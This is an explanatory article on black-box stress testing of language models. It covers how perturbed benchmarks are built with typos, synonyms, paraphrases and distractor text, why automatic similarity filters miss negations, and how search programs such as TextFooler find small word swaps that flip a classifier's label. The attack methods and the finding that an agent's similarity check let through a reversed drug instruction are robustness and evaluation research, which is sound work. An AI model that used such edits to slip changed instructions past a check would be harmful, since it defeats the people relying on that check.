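# Black-box stress tests of language models: how perturbed benchmarks are built, checked and interpreted

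## What does it mean to stress-test a language model from the outside?

In a black-box stress test of a language model, the tester takes questions with known answers, changes their wording, spelling or layout, and measures how the model's answers change. The tester sees only the text that goes in and comes out, not the inside of the model. Software engineers have tested programs this way for decades. Researchers applied the method to translation and reading systems in the late 2010s and now apply it to general chat models.

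A stress test starts with a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks, each paired with an answer that counts as correct. Each pair is called an item. For example, a general knowledge benchmark might include the question "What is the capital of Chile?" with the answer "Santiago". A model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right, so a model that answers 820 of 1,000 correctly has an accuracy of 82%.

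Developers normally test a language model on items kept out of its training data, but a high score on these items often overstates how well the model will handle new text. *SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) explains that test sets tend to share the biases of the training data, so a model can learn a shortcut that works on both and fails elsewhere. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that a single percentage is also a poor guide to fixing a model because it doesn't show where the model goes wrong.

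A perturbed benchmark contains test items whose text has been changed in a controlled way, such as by adding a typo, substituting a synonym or altering the layout. Each change is called a perturbation, and the unchanged original is the source item. The tester scores the model on both versions and subtracts to find the accuracy drop. If accuracy falls from 82% to 77%, the drop is five percentage points.

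### Black-box and white-box access

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). White-box access lets a tester inspect both. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines it to include the weights, the activations (intermediate values computed on the way to an answer), the gradients, and the ability to train the model further. A gradient measures how much a small change in one number would raise or lower another. Testers can use gradients to calculate which word in a question most influences the probability of the right answer, then change that word. A tester with only black-box access has to guess at a change, send the altered question, and look at the reply.

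The reply may be text alone or text with the probabilities of its tokens. Probabilities make a test more sensitive. For example, if a typo in the Chile question cuts the probability of "Santiago" from 0.97 to 0.55, the model may still print the same answer, and a tester who sees only text will miss the change.

Researchers use different names for this second kind of access. Casper and colleagues call it "grey-box", as does *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Ribeiro and colleagues called their method black-box even though it used probabilities. A model failed one of their tests only if its prediction changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. The broader usage is convenient for perturbed benchmarks, and it counts a test as black-box if it uses only inputs and outputs, without parameters or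 gradients.

Most people who want to test a commercial model work outside the company that owns it, and companies have reasons to limit their access. Charnock and colleagues list the risks of leaked trade secrets and stolen weights, and the staff time needed to guard against both. Outsiders can even use token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture. Third-party access therefore depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and often amounts to black-box queries through an API, the channel by which one program sends requests to another.

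Some companies have recently agreed to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator of advanced AI models, were beginning to receive much the same access as its own employees. A month later, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its evaluators would work inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they may see. In both cases, the company chose the evaluator, and the purpose is to assess risk. A university group that wants to compare five commercial models still has to send queries like any other customer. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but a comparison that also includes closed models can use only the access common to all of them.

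Working from outside limits what a tester can learn. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the findings depend on which ones the tester thought of. A tester also cannot separate the model from any filters the company has placed before or after it. The filters matter less in a study of how a product behaves, because users encounter them too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box audits on similar grounds, because they observe the behaviour of the actual system and work regardless of its internal design.

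### Augmentation for training and for testing

Machine-learning engineers have long used data augmentation, which means making altered copies of existing examples, usually to train a model. They add misspelt or reworded sentences to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. A perturbed benchmark uses the same techniques to make test examples, and leaves the model unchanged.

In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) used generated sentences first to test a system that detects offensive content and then to retrain it. An annotator wrote sentence templates with slots for names and insults, and the team generated thousands of examples from them to look for failures. They then set aside 60% of the examples for retraining and kept 40% for testing the system again. Because both sets came from the same templates,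 a better score might show only that the system had learned one annotator's phrasing. To check this, the team had four more annotators write templates independently. Anyone who uses perturbations for both testing and retraining faces the same difficulty, and a tester of a commercial model faces a version of it too, without knowing what the developer trained on.

### Testing a relation when the answer is unknown

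In software testing, an oracle is any means of telling a right output from a wrong one. Many programs have no practical oracle. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that the route it returns is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so the tester can run the program again with the ends swapped. If the two distances differ, the tester knows the program has a fault, even without knowing the correct distance.

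Chen and colleagues named the method metamorphic testing. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write its core as an implication. For a program *f* and two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂,

R_in(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ R_out(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)).

If the inputs are related by R_in, the outputs must be related by R_out. For the route finder, R_in is "same network, ends swapped" and R_out is "equal distance". For a language model, R_in might be "*x*₂ is a paraphrase of *x*₁" and R_out might be "the two answers mean the same".

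*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), by the same team, gives an example from GPT-4o. The team told the model in one sentence that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, then asked what features glaciers form. They instructed it to use only that sentence and to write "unknown" if it could not answer. It wrote "unknown", but when the team added random spaces to the input, it wrote "cirque". Extra spaces do not change the question, so at least one answer had to be wrong, and a program could detect this without an answer key.

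A broken relation shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but an intact relation is only weak evidence that they are right, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. The relations are also less exact in language than in mathematics. Cho and colleagues contrast them with the rule that *x*² equals (−*x*)², which has no exceptions. Two people can disagree about whether a given sentence is a paraphrase, because "paraphrase" has no exact definition.

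Cho and colleagues searched the literature from 1998 onwards and found no application of the idea to language systems, under its own name, before 2018. By then, language researchers had begun to devise related tests. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages of a reading-comprehension benchmark, and in work published in 2018 Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk fed misspelt and scrambled words to translation systems. In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues combined such tests in a general method called CheckList, which they tried on research models and commercial sentiment analysers (programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative). Researchers soon used language models to help write the tests. In *TestAug* (2022), Yang, Haque and colleagues used GPT-3 to produce new cases from a few examples. Early studies tested a separate program for each task, whereas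 Cho and colleagues could give four different tasks to one general model, GPT-4, by changing the instruction.

### The three test types of CheckList

The tests in CheckList are now mainly of historical interest, but its vocabulary is still useful. A tester draws up a grid whose rows are abilities the task requires, such as handling negation, names or typos, and whose columns are three types of test.

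| Test type | What the tester expects | Example from sentiment analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The right answer to a simple case written for the purpose | "The food is not poor" should come out positive or neutral |
| Invariance | The same answer after a change that should not matter | Misspelling "thanks" as "thakns" should leave the verdict on a tweet alone |
| Directional expectation | A shift in a known direction, or none the other way | Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its verdict more positive |

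A minimum functionality test resembles the unit tests programmers write for single pieces of code, and it needs a known answer for every case. Invariance and directional tests come from metamorphic testing and need only a pair of inputs, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on unlabelled airline tweets. Perturbed benchmarks consist mostly of invariance tests, but their source items come from a benchmark, so the tester also has the answers.

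### One question through an invariance test

The tester starts with "What is the capital of Chile?" and swaps two neighbouring letters to get "What is the captial of Chile?" Toolkits can make thousands of such changes. The model receives each version separately, with everything else the same. Cho and colleagues insist that the instruction accompanying the question stay the same, because changing it might also change the answer. A person or a program then compares the answers, and must count "Santiago" and "It's Santiago de Chile" as the same answer.

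Suppose the model answers "Santiago" to the clean version and "Valparaíso" to the misspelt one. Without an answer key, the tester would know that at least one answer was wrong. With the key, the tester also knows which, and records a flip, meaning a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right between two versions of an item. One flip is weak evidence, because many models vary their answers even when the input stays the same. The tester therefore repeats the procedure over a whole benchmark and counts. An invented result for 1,000 items might look like this:

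| | Perturbed version right | Perturbed version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Source item right** | 740 | 80 |
| **Source item wrong** | 30 | 150 |

Accuracy is 82% on the source items (740 + 80) and 77% on the perturbed ones (740 + 30). The five-point drop is the difference between the two kinds of flip, (80 − 30) / 1,000. But the model flipped on 110 items, or 11% of the total, so a small drop can occur even when many answers change. With 80 flips in each direction, accuracy would not drop at all. The model may also have given two different wrong answers to some of the 150 items it got wrong both times, which would break invariance without counting as a flip or affecting accuracy.

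### Two assumptions

To draw conclusions about the model from these counts, the tester has to assume that the perturbation did not change the correct answer and that it matters whether the model can handle the perturbation.

A perturbation that meets the first condition is answer-preserving, meaning that the original answer is still correct and a reader can still work it out. "Captial" meets this condition. Cho and colleagues report that their software once turned "capital" into "apitpul", which they counted as a false alarm. The answer to the intended question is still Santiago, but it is no longer clear what that question is. Even a one-letter edit can change the question. "What is the capitol of Chile?" is about a legislature's building, and Chile's congress sits in Valparaíso, so a model that answers "Valparaíso" may have read the question correctly. Whether an edit preserves the answer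 also depends on the task. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings doesn't change the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may properly raise its sentiment score. When an edit isn't answer-preserving, the tester marks a reasonable answer as an error. Human annotators can catch many such cases by reading the items.

Whether a model should withstand a change is a judgement about how it will be used, and reading the test items can't settle it. Ribeiro and colleagues had good reason to test on tweets, because the companies whose sentiment analysers they tested listed social media among the intended uses. Bhatt and colleagues inserted punctuation into swear words because people who post abuse disguise it this way, and a filter still has to catch it. It is much harder to justify requiring a model that summarises contracts to cope with shuffled letters.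 In some settings, the change should affect the output. A proofreading program that treats "captial" and "capital" alike has failed, and a chat model that replies to "apitpul" by asking what the user meant has arguably done the right thing, although an invariance test would count it as a failure. If a model doesn't need to withstand a change, the flips are real but are not a reason to avoid the model.

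## How is a perturbed test set made from an existing corpus?

To build a perturbed test set, a team picks a benchmark and decides which parts of each question must stay as they are. A program then changes some of the rest, and automatic filters discard versions that look faulty. The team stores each surviving version beside the original, with a record of what changed and by how much. A program can easily change a sentence, but it is much harder to check automatically that the new version means the same thing.

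### Choosing the corpus and protecting the answer

The format of the source items limits what a tester can change. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) reworded three benchmarks with different formats. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, SQuAD has questions whose answers the model must copy from a Wikipedia passage, and AMEGA has open questions about clinical cases. A program can freely reword a SQuAD passage except for the answer, because the scorer looks for those exact words. The team therefore told the language model doing the rewording to leave the answer unchanged.

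The team also told the model to keep technical terms, but it didn't always do so. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the usual name of Maslow's theory, but the model changed it to "Ladder of necessities". It also changed a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", the name of another theory, to "Anticipation-benefit". A reader can probably still find the answer, but first has to work out which theories the options refer to. If a tested model fails on the new version, the missing names may be the reason, so the failure is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary synonyms.

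Answer strings, numbers, negations, names and technical terms usually need to stay unchanged, but the list depends on the task. TextAttack, a toolkit from 2020, includes a routine that replaces place names and numbers. In a sentence about wanting to visit Japan although the tickets cost 500 dollars, it changed Japan to Chile in one version and the price to 75 dollars in another. Either change is acceptable in a sentiment test, but the new price changes the answer in a reading test that asks what the tickets cost.

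### The families of change

An invented question can show how the main kinds of perturbation work: "Which of these metals is not attracted by a magnet?" The options are A) iron, B) nickel, C) copper and D) cobalt, and the answer is copper. The tester must leave "not" and the names of the metals unchanged.

| Family | New version | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Character noise | Which of these metlas is not attracted by a magnet? | Swaps two neighbouring letters |
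| Word substitution | Which of these metals is not pulled by a magnet? | Replaces a word with a near-synonym |
| Syntactic rewriting | Which of these metals does a magnet not attract? | Turns a passive verb into an active one |
| Style change | so which of these metals won't stick to a magnet | Has a language model rewrite the question casually |
| Irrelevant text | Which of these metals is not attracted by a magnet? The school bus leaves at nine. | Appends a sentence |
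| Option order | The same question, with copper as option A | Shuffles the options and updates the answer key |

**Character noise** is the simplest to compute. RobTest, a toolkit described in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023), makes typos by deleting, inserting, replacing, swapping or repeating a character. It can also replace letters with lookalikes, such as "â" for "a", or respell a word by its sound. Small edits can affect a language model because it processes text as tokens. A common word such as "metals" may be a single token, while "metlas" breaks into several fragments that seldom occur together in training data. Random edits sometimes produce another real word, as when TextAttack deleted a letter from "create" and got "crate". Some programs imitate keyboard slips or reuse misspellings from real text.

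**Word substitution** needs a source of candidate words, and three are common. One is a dictionary such as WordNet, which groups words that share a meaning. Most words have several meanings, so a program that ignores the context may pick the wrong group. When TextAttack used WordNet to replace up to 40% of the words in the sentence about Japan, one result was "I'd love to plump to Nihon but the tickets are 500 clam". Each substitute is a synonym in some sense. "Clam" is slang for a dollar, and "to plump for" something is to choose it.

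Programs can also find candidates with word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. The program takes as candidates the words whose lists are most similar to the original word's. Opposites also occur in similar contexts ("a hot day", "a cold day"), so testers prefer embeddings adjusted to make the lists for opposites less similar.

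The third source is a masked language model, which fills in a blank. The program hides "attracted" in the magnet question, and the model predicts likely replacements. These fit the sentence well but may not keep its meaning, since "damaged" also fits the blank. Chen, Gao and colleagues show a film review in which a program of this kind replaced "love" with "hate" but kept the label "positive".

**Syntactic rewriting** keeps most of the words but changes the sentence structure. Kostić and colleagues first ran a dependency parser, a program that labels each word's grammatical role and links it to the word it depends on. In the magnet question, a parser would find a passive subject ("which of these metals"), a passive auxiliary ("is") and an agent ("by a magnet"). These meet the team's conditions for turning a passive sentence into an active one. To turn an active sentence into a passive one,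 the sentence must have a subject and a direct object, the subject can't be "it", and the main verb can't be "have". The team defined eight such transformations, and when several applied, the program chose one at random. A language model then wrote the new sentence from the labelled parts.

The method works only where the grammar allows it, so some sentences change a lot and others hardly at all. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), which used parsers to alter answers, lists this unevenness and the need for a reliable parser in each language among its limitations.

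**Paraphrases and style changes** by a language model can alter vocabulary, structure and tone together. The tester can ask for casual English, legal prose or a regional dialect, or have the model translate the question into another language and back. These versions tend to be more fluent than dictionary substitutions, but a tester who finds a drop in performance can't easily tell which of the many changes caused it. The model may also write a different version the next time. Kostić and colleagues reduced both problems in their synonym test by fixing the random seed and having the model list every word it had replaced.

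**Irrelevant text** tests whether a model can ignore information it doesn't need. RobTest appended "True is not False." to a sentence about a romantic comedy. Kostić and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding unrelated text to primary-school maths problems caused large drops in accuracy. The added text must not affect the answer. In the magnet question, "The school bus leaves at nine" is safe, but "Copper coins don't stick to fridges" reveals the answer.

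**Changes of layout and option order** do not alter the wording. A program can double some spaces, break lines or put the text in capitals. It can also shuffle the options, and must then update the answer key. If the option "copper" moves from C to A and the model answers "C" both times, the model may be biased toward that letter.

### What automatic filters catch and miss

Programs that make thousands of changes produce some bad ones, so testers remove them with automatic filters before anyone reads the results. Each filter computes a score for the changed text and discards the text if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

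The most common filter compares embeddings of whole sentences. If the two sentences have embeddings *u* and *v*, their cosine similarity is

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. Another filter uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁ … *wᵢ*₋₁)),

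so a text made of predictable tokens scores low. Testers also count grammatical errors with a checking program, or limit how many words or characters may change.

| Filter | A fair version it may discard | A faulty version it may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | A paraphrase that shares few words with the original | An instruction with "withhold" changed to "administer" |
| Perplexity | A question with an ordinary typo | A fluent question with its "not" missing |
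| Grammar check | A question in dialect or casual style | "What is the currency of Chile?" in place of "capital" |
| Limit on the amount of change | A complete rewording | "Capitol" in place of "capital" |

The magnet question without its "not" would probably pass all four filters. "Which of these metals is attracted by a magnet?" is fluent and grammatical and differs from the original by one short word, but it has three correct answers.

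Similarity scores handle negation badly because a reversal often changes one word while a paraphrase changes many. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used nine embedding models to compare "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. The paraphrase scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and the negation between 0.93 and 0.97. Eight of the nine models scored the negation higher, and one gave a tie. But in a larger set of sentences, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation in 77% of the cases where people had judged it nearly equivalent to the original.

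Longer texts can make the problem worse. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two versions of a long sentence about research grants that differ only in the words "very well". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a check in a working AI agent system that was meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer matched the original. The check used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.60 and raised no alarm for any of 56 edits that changed the meaning. One edit changed an instruction to medical staff from withholding a study drug to administering it, and the two versions scored 0.9608. Other undetected edits changed quantities or replaced "must" with "should".

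A higher threshold would not have helped much. The harmful edits scored between 0.832 and 0.9997 and the faithful rewrites between 0.869 and 0.993, so the two ranges overlap almost completely. Even with a threshold fitted to the test data, the check did little better than chance. Some embedding models did much better when Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, so embeddings can capture the difference in meaning. But a real test set mixes light and heavy rewording, and the amount of shared wording then affects the score far more than the difference in meaning does. Frias's sets have only ten pairs per condition and come from one project, but the results agree with Cao's larger comparison on negation, which makes the basic finding hard to dismiss.

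Filters of this kind also throw away good items. Chen, Gao and colleagues had people judge whether altered sentences were still valid, then ranked the same sentences by similarity, grammatical errors and perplexity. None of the three measures consistently ranked valid sentences above invalid ones. The amount of change worked better, because lightly edited sentences were more often valid. Limiting the amount of change is therefore useful for typos and synonyms, but it doesn't catch a deleted "not", which is a small edit that reverses the meaning.

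A tester can add a check that every protected word and number is still there. This would catch the missing "not", but it would also discard the fair rewording "Which of these metals fails to stick to a magnet?" Automatic filters can reduce the number of bad items, but people still have to read a sample of what remains.

### Pairing and recording

If 700 of 1,000 perturbed versions pass the filters, the tester should compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the 700 source items they came from, not all 1,000. Long or complicated questions may fail the filters more often, and if they are also harder, the remaining set will be easier than the full benchmark.

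Some versions may also be identical to their source. A program that changes American spellings to British ones leaves a sentence unchanged if it contains no American spellings. If a share *r* of the items changed, and accuracy on those fell by *d* points, accuracy over the whole set falls by *r* × *d* points, provided the model gives the same answers to the unchanged items. A ten-point drop on 40% of the items is therefore a four-point drop overall. For this reason, *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues) reports the share of sentences changed next to each change in score. One of its programs altered only 1% of the sentences in a set of film reviews, so the unchanged score there is not evidence that the model can withstand the change.

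The record for each version should include the source item, the type of change and its strength, the random seed and any other settings. The strength is needed to interpret a result, because accuracy can change greatly with it. Chen, Gao and colleagues added typos to film-review sentences and tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they used as a sentiment classifier. Its accuracy was 95.3% on clean text. Averaged over many random versions of each sentence, it fell to 90.1% at a strength of 0.05 and to 65.5% at 0.3.

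### Searching for a change that fools the model

In a fixed perturbation, the program chooses the change without using the model's answers, so every model receives the same text. A tester can also search for a change that makes a particular model fail. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes TextFooler, a widely used search program that requires the probability the model assigns to each label but no access to the model's internals.

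Consider a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It reads "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" and returns "positive" with an invented probability of 0.91. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and sends the shortened sentence back. If the label stays the same, the importance of word *w* is the fall in the probability of the original label *Y*:

*I*(*w*) = *F*_Y(*X*) − *F*_Y(*X* without *w*).

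If deleting a word changes the label, the program adds the rise in the new label's probability to the fall in the old label's. Suppose deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.91 to 0.38 and raises the probability of the new label, "negative", from 0.09 to 0.62. The importance of "superb" is then (0.91 − 0.38) + (0.62 − 0.09) = 1.06. Deleting "acting" lowers the probability of "positive" only to 0.88, so its importance is 0.03. Deleting "thin" raises it to 0.96, so its importance is −0.05. The program ranks the words by importance, removes function words such as "the" from the ranking, and starts with "superb".

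For each word, the program collects up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 from an embedding built for finding synonyms. It keeps those with the same part of speech, tries each in the sentence, and discards any that bring the sentence's similarity to the original below a threshold. If any remaining candidates change the classifier's label, the program picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the original label and moves to the next word. Here "splendid" might lower the probability to 0.55, and replacing "acting" with "performing" might then lower it to 0.47. The classifier now returns "negative" for "The plot is thin but the performing is splendid", which most readers would still call a positive review.

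Jin and colleagues tried this on BERT, a leading language model of the time. Changing about one word in six cut its accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. The search took an average of 166 queries for reviews about 20 words long and more than 4,400 for news articles of almost 900 words, so a tester who pays per query has a reason to prefer short texts.

A result of 11.5% is not comparable with an accuracy drop from a fixed perturbation, because the model counted as right only if it withstood every attempt. The difference can be large even without a search. In the RobTest experiments, at a typo strength of 0.05, RoBERTa classified 90.1% of random versions correctly. When Chen, Gao and colleagues counted a sentence as correct only if the model got all of its versions right, with at least 100 versions per sentence, the score was 35.5%. The average is a better guide to how a model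 will perform for ordinary users, who type a question once, while the stricter count suits a system that faces people who will keep trying until something works.

The result also depends on the settings of the search. *Lost In Translation* (2023) lists settings for TextFooler that allow 40 candidates and a word similarity as low as 0.5, but another study can use different settings and still call its test TextFooler. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) found that stricter similarity thresholds made BERT look far more robust. A search also tends to collect invalid items, because changing the meaning of a text is an easy way to change the label. Chen, Gao and colleagues had people check the altered texts from three search programs, and between 20% and 32% were valid.

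### When the model returns only a label

Many services return a label or an answer but no probabilities. The deletion test then gives little information, because removing one word seldom changes the label, and all the words whose removal leaves it unchanged look equally unimportant. *TextDecepter* (2020) identifies this as the main obstacle to a search that uses only labels.

One solution is to work from large pieces to small ones. As *TextHacker* (2022) describes it, the TextDecepter program first looks for the sentence that matters most to the label and then for the critical word inside it. Other programs start at the opposite end. They replace many words with random synonyms until the label changes, then try to undo as much of the damage as possible while keeping the new label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) does this with a population of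 altered texts, which the program improves by querying the model and looking at the labels. *HQA-Attack* (2024) states the goal formally as

*x*\* = argmax Sim(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*.

Among the altered texts *x*′ to which the classifier *f* no longer gives the true label *y*, the goal is to find the one most similar to the original *x*. A program again scores the similarity, and such scores handle negation poorly.

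If a chat model's answers vary, a tester can also send the same question many times and use the share of each answer as a rough probability. With 20 repetitions, that share can be off by about 20 percentage points, and the test requires 20 times as many queries. Fixed perturbations need only one answer to each version, which is one reason most benchmarks for commercial chat models use them.

### TextAttack and NL-Augmenter

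Toolkits package these methods so that researchers can reuse them across studies. One toolkit, TextAttack, splits the work into parts that a tester can combine. A transformation generates changes, and a list of constraints filters out some of them. Two other settings control the share of words to change (10% by default) and the number of versions to make. The constraint list is empty by default, so the standard settings apply no quality filter.

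Dhole and colleagues built NL-Augmenter by inviting researchers to contribute code. They received 170 submissions and accepted 117 transformations and 23 filters. The transformations range from British spelling and emoji to the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. The filters select part of a dataset, such as long questions or those that contain numbers, and do not check the quality of altered text. At least two reviewers looked at each transformation and its example outputs, and the organisers rejected any that changed the correct label without keeping track of it.

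Each transformation has tags for properties such as the languages it supports and whether it preserves meaning. Contributors could review the tags, but some rest on personal judgement. When Dhole and colleagues tried the transformations on four older models, those tagged "always preserved" for meaning caused larger drops in performance than those tagged "possibly changed". On one film-review set, the average drops were 9.8% and 5.5%. They suggest that the models may have depended on surface wording. But the two groups also contain different kinds of change, and some tags may be wrong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of meaning.

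### FLUKE

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) designed *FLUKE* to cover the structure of language more systematically. Its 17 tests range from spelling, capital letters and punctuation, through word formation, grammar and meaning, to casual style and Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. Three test for biases, for instance by replacing names and objects with ones from regions that training data probably covers poorly.

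The team drew random items from the test sets of six tasks and had GPT-4o make one kind of change at a time. To keep the changes small, they used a program to remove versions that differed from the original more than expected. The program measured this difference by Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

People then checked the items for the four classification tasks in two stages. In the first, up to four annotators judged whether the text had the intended change and was still fluent. GPT-4o's success varied with the type of change, with 93% of the casual rewrites passing but only half of those that replaced a simple word with one formed with a prefix or suffix. In the second stage, annotators answered the altered question without seeing the original answer, and could say that they weren't sure. The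 researchers used these responses to drop ambiguous items and correct the answer key where the change had altered the answer. For the two generation tasks, the researchers skipped the first stage and did the second themselves. About 100 items remained for each test in each task.

The answer key needed checking because a perturbation can change the correct answer. In one maths item, a class has twelve girls and twelve boys. A third of the girls and a quarter of the boys play for the varsity team, and the question is how many students do not, which gives 17. GPT-4o changed the second statement so that the fractions describe the students who are *not* on the team, which makes the answer 7. The researchers kept this item with its new answer. They rejected another in which "blue birds" had become "sprat birds", because "sprat" was used as a nonsense word and nobody could say whether to count those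 birds as blue.

Otmakhova and colleagues score a model by the share of items on which it flips. For *N* items,

*U* = (100 / *N*) Σ |*mᵢ* − *oᵢ*|,

where *oᵢ* is 1 if the model got the original right and 0 if not, and *mᵢ* is the same for the altered version. *U* counts improvements as well as failures, because a model that succeeds only after rewording also depends on the wording. The table gives averages over the models in each task, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1.

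| Task | Average *U* over all tests | *U* for spelling | Test with the highest *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in a text | 8.4 | 5.0 | Names from other regions, 25.8 |
| Deciding whom a pronoun refers to | 11.1 | 5.5 | Active to passive, 26.2 |
| School mathematics | 2.9 | 0.8 | Negation, 12.8 |
| Following detailed instructions | 10.5 | 5.8 | Negation, 23.2 |

The most damaging change differed from task to task, so testing only typos would have missed most of the failures. A high *U* doesn't always mean worse performance. For example, the models were usually better at finding unfamiliar regional names than the original ones. Models trained to reason step by step did better than others at mathematics and worse at finding names. Size helped up to a point. On the maths items, the average for Llama 3.1 fell from 10.8 with 8 billion parameters to 4.2 with 70 billion, but was 5.5 with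 405 billion.

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that fluent changes of grammar, style or meaning do more harm than corrupted text. Much of the evidence comes from negation, which changed the correct answer in about half the items of some tasks. In those items the model had to notice a change in the question, whereas in a typo test it has to ignore one, and *U* counts both kinds of failure the same way. *U* also includes flips that would have occurred if the model had answered the same text twice. With 100 items, each flip adds one point to *U*, so small differences between tests mean little.

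GPT-4o both wrote the changes and took the tests, so it might have had an advantage on the types of change it could make well. The team found no clear relation between how often annotators accepted GPT-4o's changes of a given type and how robust the model was to that type, but a comparison over so few types could miss a moderate effect.

### The perturber service

Two studies that both report accuracy "with typos" may have edited the text in quite different ways. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents an open-source IBM tool that gives testers a common set of definitions, with 68 named perturbations in 11 families. Some change letters, words or layout, and others rewrite the text with a language model or alter the structured formats that programs use to exchange data. A tester sends the tool a text, the name of one perturbation, any settings and a seed, and receives the altered text. The tool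 doesn't run the model under test or compute a score. Ten of the perturbations are also available in the version used by Brittlebench, a larger study of recent models.

Each request makes one change. To make two changes, a tester sends the result back in a second request, and the order matters. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then joining the words gives "HelloWorld", but joining them first gives "Helloworld". The rule-based changes always produce the same output from the same text, settings and seed, but the output of the 16 changes that call a language model may vary.

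Tran checked whether the changes preserved meaning by asking another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to compare each altered text with the original. Because a lenient judge might approve everything that looks similar, Tran also measured the edit distance between the texts. The judge found the same meaning in every case for changes of layout and padding, and in 74% of cases for word-level changes. For changes meant to alter the content, the average was 15%, so the judge did not approve everything. But the test used only six source texts, and some verdicts are questionable. For example, the judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which "Paris" does not seem to answer.

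Tran also gives early results from ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. The tool changed only the question and left the options alone, which avoids the problem with Maslow's hierarchy. When it doubled some of the spaces in "Which of these objects is opaque?", one model changed its answer from a brick wall to stained glass windows. The published examples are all failures, chosen to illustrate the effect. Average accuracy fell by only 2.3 points with typos and 0.3 with extra spaces. Replacing a word with a commonly confused one, such as "of" with "off", changed about fifty of each model's answers, but average accuracy fell by less than a point because many of those answers went from wrong to right.

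## How do people check that a perturbed question is still a fair one?

A perturbed test set's validity rate is the share of its items that human checkers judge to have the same correct answers as the original questions. Published rates range from about 10% to 99.8%, largely because researchers asked checkers different questions about different kinds of item.

### Four questions about one item

A tester can ask an annotator whether the original answer is still right, whether the text means the same as before, whether a reader can work out the answer, and whether the text reads naturally. An item can pass some of these checks and fail others, as the table shows for five versions of the magnet question, whose options are iron, nickel, copper and cobalt.

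| Version | Is copper still right? | Same meaning? | Can a reader answer it? | Natural? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these metlas is not attracted by a magnet? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a typing slip |
| Which of these metals is not enticed by a lodestone? | Yes | Roughly | Yes, with effort | No |
| Which of these metals do electricians use for house wiring? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which of these metals is attracted by a magnet? | No | No | No, three options fit | Yes |
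| Which of these is not by a? | Yes, for the intended question | Lost | No | No |

The wiring question is answer-preserving, because copper is right and a reader can work that out. But it tests different knowledge, so a model's failure on it isn't evidence of sensitivity to wording. The meaning can also stay the same while the answer changes. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that must label sentences as Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps a sentence's meaning but changes its correct label.

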